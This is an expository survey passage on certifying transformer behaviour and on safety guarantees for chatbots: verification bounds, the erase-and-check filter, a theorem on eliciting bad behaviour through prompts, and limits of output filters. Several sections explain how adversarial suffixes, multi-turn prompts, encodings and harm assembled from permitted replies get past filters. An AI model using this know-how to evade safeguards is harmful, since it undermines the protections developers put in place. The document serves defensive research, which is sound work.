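where $\gamma$ is a new variable between $-1$ and 1. This expression ranges from $-0.75$ to 3, although ReLU never outputs a negative number and plain intervals would give the correct range of 0 to 3. In exchange, the zonotope still records how the output depends on $\beta$, which later layers can use. Each bend adds a generator, so verifiers sometimes remove generators to keep the computation fast, which makes the set looser.

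### Multiplying values by attention weights

Attention first turns scores into weights. If each score lies in a known interval, the smallest weight that position $j$ can have comes from its lowest score and everyone else's highest. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gives the formula

$$a_j^{\text{lo}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne j} e^{\,s_l^{\text{hi}} - s_j^{\text{lo}}}},$$

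and the largest weight follows by swapping "lo" and "hi". For three positions with scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.16 and 0.58. These limits are exact for each weight separately, but all three weights can't be 0.58 at once, because they have to add up to one.

The layer then multiplies the weights by the values, and here treating related quantities as independent is costly. Take two positions. One has a value $v$ between 1 and 2, and the other has the value 0. Suppose the first position's score exceeds the other's by $2 - v$, so that its weight is $\text{sigmoid}(2 - v)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The layer's output is then

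$$v \cdot \text{sigmoid}(2 - v).$$

The weight lies between 0.5 and 0.73. Interval arithmetic multiplies the lower bounds of the weight and $v$, then their upper bounds, which gives a range of 0.5 to 1.46 for the product. But the weight is 0.73 only when $v$ is 1, and it is 0.5 when $v$ is 2, so the product can't reach either bound.

| Method | Range of the output |
|---|---|
| Value and weight treated as independent | 0.50 to 1.46 |
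| Zonotope | 0.73 to 1.07 |
| True range | 0.73 to 1.00 |

The zonotope does better because it represents the value as $1.5 + 0.5\beta$ and the weight as about $0.619 - 0.116\beta + 0.004\gamma$. The two $\beta$ coefficients have opposite signs, which captures how one quantity falls as the other rises. Multiplying the two expressions gives terms in $\beta^2$ and $\beta\gamma$, which a zonotope can't represent, so the verifier replaces them with their ranges. This replacement causes most of the remaining error.

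Another approach bounds each product by a flat plane. If $x$ lies in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, then $(x - l_x)(u_y - y)$ can't be negative, and expanding it gives

$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

Starting from $(u_x - x)(y - l_y)$ gives another valid plane. If $x$ is the value, $y$ is the weight, and a straight line bounds the sigmoid from above, the plane in the formula puts the output below 1.24 and the other puts it below 1.01. Neither plane is always better. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the first verifier for transformers, made the same choice of plane for every product. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of the two and adjusts it for each product until the proof succeeds or time runs out.

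### How the error grows with depth

The next layer has to treat the whole enclosure as possible, including the parts that no input can reach. If three layers in a row apply the function from the example, the range from interval arithmetic is 3.6 times too wide after one layer, 5.5 times after two and 7.2 times after three.

In real models the growth can be much faster. Shi's group trained small transformers to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They measured how far one word's embedding could move in any direction before the verifier could no longer prove that the classification stayed the same. The table gives the average certified distance over ten reviews, next to the distance to the nearest real word that changed the classification.

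| Layers | Intervals | Planes | Nearest word that changed the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The models hardly became more fragile with depth, as the last column shows, but the certified distance fell sharply. With three layers, the better method certified only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word.

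*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a synthetic four-layer transformer. When the verifier passed a set through one layer after another, it could certify only 12.5% of its test cases at the third layer and none at the fourth, even for very small changes to the input. The paper avoids this by approximating all the earlier layers with a single linear map. However, it estimates the approximation's error from 30 sampled points, and the error might be larger elsewhere, so the result is strong evidence rather than a proof.

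Text generation requires the verifier to repeat its analysis for each new token. After one pass through the model, the verifier has a set of final vectors. If every vector in this set produces the same token, the next step can continue with that token. If the set can produce three different tokens, the verifier has to follow all three. With three possibilities at every step, there are about 3.5 billion continuations after 20 tokens. The verifier could instead cover the three embeddings with one set, but that set would also contain vectors that belong to no token, and it would no longer record which prompts led to which token. Certificates for classifiers avoid this problem because a classifier gives only one answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) suggests instead matching types of transformer with simpler abstract machines whose abilities are already well understood.

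### Describing prompts as a set

Verifiers work with continuous sets, but prompts are made of discrete tokens. The most direct solution is to list every permitted prompt and run the model on each. A ten-word prompt with four synonyms for each word has $5^{10}$ versions, or almost ten million.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) describe a more compact option. For each position, they take the convex hull of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, which is the smallest convex set containing them. They allow every combination of points across positions. A proof for this set covers all ten million versions at once. But the set also contains points that match no token, so a proof can fail because of an input that no actual text produces.

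Replacing the convex hull of the token embeddings with a box adds even more points that aren't tokens. The hull of two embeddings is a line segment, but if they differ in all 768 entries, the smallest box around them has $2^{768}$ corners, only two of which are tokens.

A ball around a word's embedding, as in the Yelp experiment, can have the opposite problem. If no other token's embedding lies inside the ball, the certificate doesn't cover any change that someone could make by typing.

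These sets also keep the number of tokens fixed. Inserting a word shifts every later token to a new position, which changes the model's input at all of those positions. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents a verifier that can handle such edits by tracking positions.

A free choice of ten tokens is far harder to certify than a few synonyms, partly because it allows many more prompts. The embeddings also vary more, since synonyms tend to have similar embeddings while an arbitrary token can be very different from the one it replaces. Ataei proves that if each attention score can vary over an interval of width at most $\Delta$, each attention weight stays within a factor of $e^{\Delta}$ of its value at the middle of those intervals. For $\Delta = 0.1$, the weight can change by at most about 11%. For $\Delta = 10$, the factor is 22,000, so the resulting bound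 may be no tighter than the range from 0 to 1. The single-layer theorem is weak for the same reason when $\alpha$ is large.

### An exact answer for one attention head

For a single attention head, there is a way to handle even a free choice of ten tokens exactly. Ataei considers one number read from the head's output, such as how far the output points in a chosen direction. Let $h_j$ be the contribution of the value at position $j$ to that number, and $s_j$ its score. The output is

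$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Since the denominator is positive, the output can reach a level $\lambda$ exactly when some choice of tokens gives

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0.$$

If the query is fixed, each term depends on the token at only one position. The largest possible sum can therefore be found by choosing the token that maximizes the term at each position separately, without trying combinations.

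Suppose the imposed tokens all have a value of 0 and their exponentiated scores add up to 20. Each of two control positions can hold token A, with $e^s = 1$ and $h = 5$, or token B, with $e^s = 10$ and $h = 2$. At $\lambda = 1$, the imposed text contributes $-20$, each A contributes 4, and each B contributes 10. Choosing B twice gives the largest possible sum, which is zero, so the output cannot exceed 1.

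This applies to the first layer of a model when the control tokens come before the imposed text, because the query then comes from the last imposed token and is fixed. With Falcon's vocabulary, testing one value of $\lambda$ requires evaluating 655,360 combinations of token and position instead of $10^{48}$ prompts. About 20 such tests would locate the largest output to within a millionth of its possible range.

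The shortcut doesn't extend to later layers, where the vector at each position depends on many tokens, so the verifier can't choose the best option for each position independently. The query also varies, and Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard when a query and a key both vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always bound the output to within 1/200 of its range once the score can vary by an amount between about 1 and 2. This result is about boxes, so it doesn't show that real prompts are equally hard to analyse.

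Much better bounds are possible for small changes. If a verifier treats weights and values as independent, its error can shrink only in proportion to the size of the permitted change. Ataei's method keeps the two linked, so halving the permitted change cuts the error to roughly a quarter. On all the attention heads of GPT-2 small, its bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of two standard methods based on straight-line bounds. The softmax function itself was not the main obstacle. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) had already tightened the bounds for softmax, but left the products of weights and values to existing methods.

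### What verifiers have certified

Most results for whole transformers concern small classifiers. The models in the Yelp experiment had at most three layers, and Shi's group considered BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, too hard to verify tightly. They also removed part of layer normalization to make verification easier.

A year later, *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended zonotopes to softmax and to products of uncertain quantities. The method certified distances that were on average 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. It was also the first to certify long sequences in which every word could be replaced by any of its synonyms. Checking the combinations one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

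Later improvements on the method of Shi's group have been smaller. *GaLileo* reports certified distances up to 3.24 times as large. Liu and colleagues report a factor of up to 3.6, with the largest gains on their deepest models, which had six layers. The only pretrained model they tested was TinyBERT, which has four layers. All their tests allowed only one word to change at a time.

Ladner and Althoff work with larger and more recent models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, but they verify one layer at a time. Researchers who want to understand a model often train a simpler network, whose features people can label, to imitate part of it. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how far this imitation can differ from the original, but they don't certify what the model will output.

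Their starting sets also come from samples rather than a proof. They took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced or rephrased words, recorded the activations at one layer, and drew a box around those activations. The certificate covers every point in that box, but another paraphrase could produce an activation outside it.

For the first layer they tested in Llama 3.2 1B, they also searched for inputs that made the imitation as inaccurate as possible. When one word could be replaced by a synonym, the search found a median error of 0.055 and the verifier proved a median limit of 0.225. When another model could rewrite the whole sentence, these figures were 0.187 and 1.935. The true median worst-case error lies between the search's inner estimate and the verifier's outer one. The ratio of the outer estimate to the inner one rose from about 4 to about 10 as the permitted changes became larger.

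Box size has an even stronger effect in GPT-2. At layer 6, the median proved limit was about 11 when every entry could vary by 0.01 in either direction, 320 when it could vary by 0.1, and 51,200 when it could vary by 0.5. In the boxes around real paraphrases at that layer, the widest entry had a median half-width of 0.69, although most entries presumably varied less.

Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Enclosures often become too loose after several layers, and the model may be too large to analyse in one run. They propose choosing an input box for each block and proving that every output of that block fits inside the next block's box. If all these proofs succeed, together they cover the whole model, and no set has to pass through more than one block. For GPT-2's layer 6, however, the boxes they can currently use are about five times too small. Enlarging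 a box also enlarges the set of outputs from its block, so the next box may have to grow too. Each new box also discards the relations between entries that a zonotope would have kept.

Some of the desired guarantees are also false. In Ladner and Althoff's tests, replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. No verifier, however precise, could prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases. A weaker guarantee, that one forbidden token is never the top prediction, could still hold when the prediction changes.

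### Certifying a filter around the model

A developer can certify a filter that checks prompts before they reach the language model, which avoids having to analyse the model itself. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with a procedure called erase-and-check, which protects against attackers who disguise a harmful request by adding tokens to it.

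In the simplest version, the attacker can add tokens only at the end. The procedure gives the filter the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until it has removed $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any of these texts, the procedure rejects the prompt. When the attacker has added at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened texts is exactly the original request. So if the filter flags the original request $P$, the procedure also rejects $P$ followed by any addition $\alpha$ of up to $d$ tokens:

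$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha| \le d.$$

Here both functions equal 1 for a prompt judged harmful and 0 otherwise, and the average is over a collection of harmful requests. The proof does not depend on how the filter works, so it avoids the difficulties of analysing attention.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, instructed to classify prompts, flagged 92% of 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 in its test set. With only 120 requests tested, the 95% confidence interval for DistilBERT's true rate extends down to 97%. These rates also apply to the disguised versions, without any need to test an attack. Without the procedure, 12 tokens chosen by a version of GCG were enough to get every harmful request past the DistilBERT filter.

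The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 50-token prompt that may contain 20 added tokens, the numbers of texts to check are:

| Position of the added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 114 trillion |

The DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to protect against just six added tokens when they could be scattered through the text. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the shortened texts, but these do not provide the guarantee.

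More checks also mean more chances to reject a safe prompt. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 811 checks would reject 56% of safe prompts. The measured results were much better, partly because Kumar and colleagues had trained DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts. The procedure accepted 98.3% of 120 safe prompts when it removed blocks of up to 30 tokens, but the theorem does not guarantee that safe prompts will be accepted.

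The guarantee for harmful prompts holds only if the filter flags the original request. It covers added tokens but not rewording, so an attacker can describe the same goal in words the filter has never flagged. The investigator models described earlier write fluent prompts from scratch, and removing tokens from such a prompt may not leave any text the filter flags. The certificate also covers only the filter's verdict on the prompt, not what the language model writes in response to a prompt that passes.

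## Judging what reachability implies for safety guarantees

A certificate for a filter falls well short of what many developers would like to promise, which is that their chatbot never gives anyone a working recipe for a nerve agent. A promise like this is an output-level guarantee. It names a class of outputs and a class of inputs, and claims that no such input leads to such an output, or that this happens with at most a stated probability. Research on reachability seems to rule these guarantees out by a short argument:

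1. For almost any output, some prompt makes the model produce it.
2. A guarantee has to exclude some outputs for every prompt.
3. Therefore nobody can give such a guarantee for the model alone.

The conclusion follows only if people can send the prompts in step 1 and "almost any output" includes the outputs the developer wants to exclude.

### The argument at its strongest

Jiang and Haghtalab conclude from their surjectivity proofs that, at least in theory, safety training can't stop several common types of model from producing harmful outputs. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), and their theorem covers prompts made of ordinary sentences.

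They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the ill-behaved component's share before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. But a prompt $s$ changes the shares. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)},$$

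so a prompt that is a thousand times as likely under $P_-$ as under $P_+$ multiplies the odds by a thousand.

The theorem also needs a behaviour score, which rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and it makes two assumptions about the components. However many sentences $P_-$ has already produced, its distribution for the next one must differ from that of $P_+$ by an average KL divergence of more than $\beta$. And the average score of $P_-$ must be at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every possible prompt. Then for any $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt with a length of

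$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score for the next sentence below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

Because the length depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, making the bad component a million times rarer adds only $13.8/\beta$ sentences. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ is between 5 and 20. With these estimates and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives one to seven sentences. Generating 1,000 replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds at most 1.4 sentences.

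### What the mixture theorem assumes

Wolf and colleagues summarize their theorem as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but its assumptions require more. A model that makes one sentence in a thousand rude, whatever the prompt, has a positive probability of rudeness that no prompt can increase. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because no component of it stays rude. As texts get longer, the probability that they are mostly rude eventually falls below any fixed $\alpha$. The theorem therefore applies to a real model only if safety training has left a persistently ill-behaved component in it, which is an empirical question.

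The evidence on this is indirect, since nobody can extract such a component from a model. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a stand-in. The original model's behaviour changed with prompt length roughly as the theorem predicts, turning bad after about three sentences. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can express in almost any sentence. Dangerous technical knowledge may not work the same way.

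Wolf and colleagues' measurements also suggest that safety training may make unwanted behaviour easier to elicit with a prompt. The estimated $\beta$ was five times as large for the chat model as for the model before safety training. If training raises $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 6 to 18 but also raises $\beta$ from 4 to 20 (invented numbers), the ratio of the two falls from 1.5 to 0.9, so the behaviour becomes much rarer in ordinary use but takes a shorter prompt to elicit. They leave this as a conjecture.

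Wolf and colleagues also suggest that limiting prompt length might serve as a guardrail, because their formula gives a longer prompt when $\alpha$ is smaller. But the formula gives a sufficient length, and they acknowledge that shorter prompts may work too. A guarantee needs a length below which no prompt works. Suppose that no sentence could multiply the odds in favour of $P_-$ by more than $e^6$, and that $P_+$ behaved well after every prompt. With $\log(1/\alpha) = 18$, it would then take at least three sentences to make the odds even. Wolf and colleagues estimate averages, which don't provide this maximum. Limiting the length of each message would not be enough in any case, because they prove that a user can spread the text over several turns. The user then needs more text in total, because the model's well-behaved replies counteract the prompts.

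### Reaching a text without adding harm

The evidence for the first step of the argument is weaker than it sounds. The high success rates in the Wikitext experiments are for single tokens, and the surjectivity proofs apply to freely chosen vectors, not typed prompts. Jiang and Haghtalab also don't claim that a non-surjective model is safe. Such a model could still produce every harmful text if the outputs it can't produce are all harmless.

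Copying supports step 1 more strongly than either of these, since a model that repeats whatever it is given can produce almost any text. But copying does little harm, because the user must already have the text. As Jiang and Haghtalab note, an attacker can't use it to obtain a private address or a weapon design.

An attacker may need to know only part of a text, however, because the model can supply the rest. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much. With robots, an output can do harm even if the attacker already knows all of it. Someone may know exactly what path a drone would have to fly to hit a target at a destructive speed, and the harm comes from making the drone fly it.

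For text, a better guarantee would exclude pairs of prompt and output. If $D$ is the set of pairs in which the output gives the user dangerous information that the prompt did not contain, the guarantee is

$$(u,\; G_r(u + x_0)) \notin D \quad \text{for every permitted prompt } u.$$

Suppose a developer guarantees that a model won't supply certain information unless the prompt already contains it. A program that only repeats its input satisfies this guarantee, even though it can produce any text. To refute the guarantee, someone therefore has to find a prompt that elicits the information without containing it, as the better tests of memorization do, and not just a prompt that produces the text.

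### The cost of finding the prompt

Theorems proving that a prompt exists don't provide a way to find it, and a prompt that nobody can find does no harm. Jiang and Haghtalab accept that the search may be intractable in the worst case but argue that this offers little protection. An attacker only needs to succeed with some harmful outputs, and the number of successful jailbreaks suggests that computing power is rarely the obstacle.

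A developer could still claim that no attacker with a given budget will find a working prompt. Cryptography relies on similar claims, but the problems behind widely used codes are precisely defined and have withstood decades of attempts to solve them. A language model changes with every release, and an untried search method may succeed even if the known ones fail.

### Guarantees that allow some failures

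Step 2 of the argument demands that a forbidden output never occurs. If a chatbot samples from its full next-token distribution, this demand fails without any theorem about prompts, because the softmax function gives every token a positive probability. (Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some outputs impossible.) Any guarantee for such a chatbot has to limit a probability, and there are two quite different ways to do this. With $F$ for the set of forbidden outputs, they are

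$$\max_{u}\, P(F \mid u) \le \theta \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[P(F \mid u)\right] \le \theta.$$

The left-hand guarantee covers every prompt, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues directly calls it into question. The right-hand guarantee covers prompts drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, such as the messages that customers normally send. It can be true even if some prompts always produce a forbidden output, provided those prompts are rare enough.

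Sampling can support a guarantee that failures are rare. If 300,000 randomly chosen conversations contain no failure, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 100,000. For a service with ten million conversations a day, that limit still allows about 100 failures a day. The guarantee also applies only to the population sampled. If the sample came from a population without attackers, and one conversation in 1,000 later comes from an attacker with a prompt that always works, the failure rate will be at least one in 1,000, or 100 times the limit.

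### How a filter changes the reachable set

The argument concludes only that a guarantee is impossible for the model alone, and companies usually deploy a model inside a larger system. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a filter as a function that passes a text $y$ if it belongs to a permitted set $A$ and otherwise replaces it with another text from $A$, such as a refusal. In control terms, the filter changes the readout. What the user can receive is now

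$$\{\, f(G_r(u + x_0)) \,\} \subseteq A,$$

for every model and every prompt. This is a complete proof of a worst-case guarantee, and it requires no knowledge of attention or embeddings. A cinema's chatbot that may only send one of 200 approved replies will never send a recipe for a nerve agent, however easily a prompt could get one out of the model behind it.

The approved list makes the chatbot much less useful, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A general assistant needs $A$ to contain every harmless text, including those nobody has written yet, so a program has to judge which texts are harmless. The set inclusion still holds, but $A$ will contain any harmful text that the program judges to be harmless.

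### Steering away from forbidden regions

A filter acts on text that already exists. Soatto and colleagues argue that censoring text with a classifier can't provide guarantees in general, because the boundary between toxic and tame sentences isn't sharp and the intervention may come too late. They propose giving the system its own control input:

$$\mathbf{x}(k+1) = F(\mathbf{x}(k), u(k), v(k)) + n(k),$$

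where $u$ is the user's input, $v$ is the designer's, and $n$ is the randomness from sampling. The designer chooses $v$ so that an adversary needs as many turns as possible to reach a toxic state, while ordinary conversations change as little as possible. (Their formula doesn't quite do this. It multiplies the size of each change by a weight that is zero for tame text, so it doesn't penalize changes to tame conversations.)

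The designer has to plan against the user's best strategy, and Soatto and colleagues don't expect this problem to be tractable for current chatbots without simplifying assumptions. They also argue that the model should learn from toxic text as well as tame text, because a system that recognizes toxic states poorly can't reliably steer away from them.

Several groups have since worked on more limited versions. *BarrierSteer* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's internal vectors to define a safe set, then corrects the vectors during decoding to keep them inside that set. The method uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the vectors can approach the boundary. The remaining clearance, measured by $b$, may shrink at a rate of at most $\lambda b$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. The clearance therefore never reaches zero, but it can become arbitrarily small, and then even a tiny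 error in the classifier matters.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, prove that a different controller maintains a minimum clearance. If $h(t)$ is the distance of the toxicity score below its permitted maximum and $h_c$ is the clearance that the designer wants, then for suitable starting states

$$h(t) \ge \min\{h(0),\, h_c\}.$$

Suppose the maximum score is 0.5, the desired clearance is 0.2, and a text starts with a score of 0.2. Its score then never rises above 0.3. If the controller's classifier can differ from the true score by up to 0.05, the true score never rises above 0.35.

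Singh and colleagues state that this guarantee does not cover deployed models. Their proof treats the layers of a transformer as continuous time and leaves out causal masking, rounding and random sampling. It also assumes that the controller can change the first token's vector by any amount, and that such changes can push the last token's vector in any direction. The second assumption is a surjectivity condition, so the safeguard depends on the same kind of property that worries Jiang and Haghtalab. A model that no input could steer would be safe from attackers, but its designers couldn't use this safeguard to steer it away from danger.

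### Harm that a filter cannot see

Glukhov and colleagues give several reasons why filters that judge meaning may fail. One is Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is acceptable, so a filter for a chatbot that writes code can't always be right. They note that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that accepts only the programs it can verify, although such a filter would reject many harmless ones.

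They also prove that a filter must permit either every text or none if forbidden content stays forbidden in any code the reader might know and the filter doesn't know which codes the reader knows. This is because any text could be an encoded version of something forbidden. But the proof assumes that the reader may know any code at all. A codebook that turns an ordinary weather report into a weapon design must already contain the design, so the model adds nothing by sending the report. The theorem is more worrying for simple codes that contain no harmful information themselves.

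Harm can also come from a combination of permitted replies. Suppose a chatbot may state each department's wage bill but not the company's total. A user can still get the total by asking about each department and adding up the answers. Even a perfect filter can't prevent this if it judges one reply at a time. It would have to consider everything the user has received, including through other accounts. Glukhov and colleagues show that the same problem arises with dangerous content, provided the user knows how the pieces fit together. They therefore recommend measures from computer security, such as access controls and monitoring users.

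### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies usually want a filter to use much less computation than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters can fail if time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that are quick to lock but take a long computation to open. Under that assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

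The theorem shows that such a model exists. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the behavior of the model in the proof may be contrived, but respond that a filter imposed from outside has to work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against an auditor who certifies a filter without seeing the model's weights, and the paper recommends giving auditors access to them. It is weaker against a developer who makes a claim about one particular model and can examine it.

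This theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter costs more and may need a safety guarantee of its own. The 2025 version also proves that if the model and a malicious user share a secret key, even filters with far more computing power fail, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem requires innocent prompts to be highly varied, so it doesn't apply if users are restricted to a menu of ten questions.

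Output filters can fail, although their task seems easier because they can read the reply. Ball and colleagues prove this even for filters with more computing power than the model, but their proof uses a measure of harm that nobody can evaluate efficiently. Their example is a long business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of client. The result doesn't apply to harms that a filter can easily recognize, for which they say output filters are trivial to build.

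### An official statement on guardrails

In June 2026, NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced a proof by one of its scientists that a finite set of guardrails can never stop every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that for any program that checks proofs about forbidden prompts, there is some truth it can't verify.

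The theorem is much weaker than the announcement. The unverifiable truth is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than a given number of bits. A filter can block the prompt without verifying this, and Vassilev even takes the prompts in the proof from the set that the policy already blocks. A filter that rejects every prompt is a finite set of rules that no prompt can get past. NIST's conclusion may well be true of chatbots that accept a wide range of requests, but the evidence for it is the long record of successful jailbreaks.

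NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. It recommends that developers constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The stated goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, which developers could achieve whether or not a working prompt exists.

### Evidence for and against each type of guarantee

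| Guarantee | What it claims | What would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, model alone | No prompt of any length produces a forbidden output | A proof covering every prompt, such as the test for tokens that can never rank first | One working prompt, or a proof that one exists |
| Bounded prompt | No prompt of up to $k$ tokens produces one | Trying every prompt, or an outer estimate that excludes the output | One working prompt within the limit; a way to exceed the limit over several messages |
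| Probabilistic | Forbidden outputs stay below a stated rate for a stated distribution of inputs | A large enough random sample from that distribution | A sample with too many failures; signs that real users send different inputs |
| Limited attacker | Nobody with a stated budget finds a working prompt | Long, well-funded searches by independent teams that fail | One success within the budget; a cheaper search method |
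| Whole-system | No forbidden text reaches the user, whatever the model writes | A proof about the filter, and a check that all text passes through it | A forbidden text that the filter accepts; an unfiltered channel; harm assembled from permitted replies |
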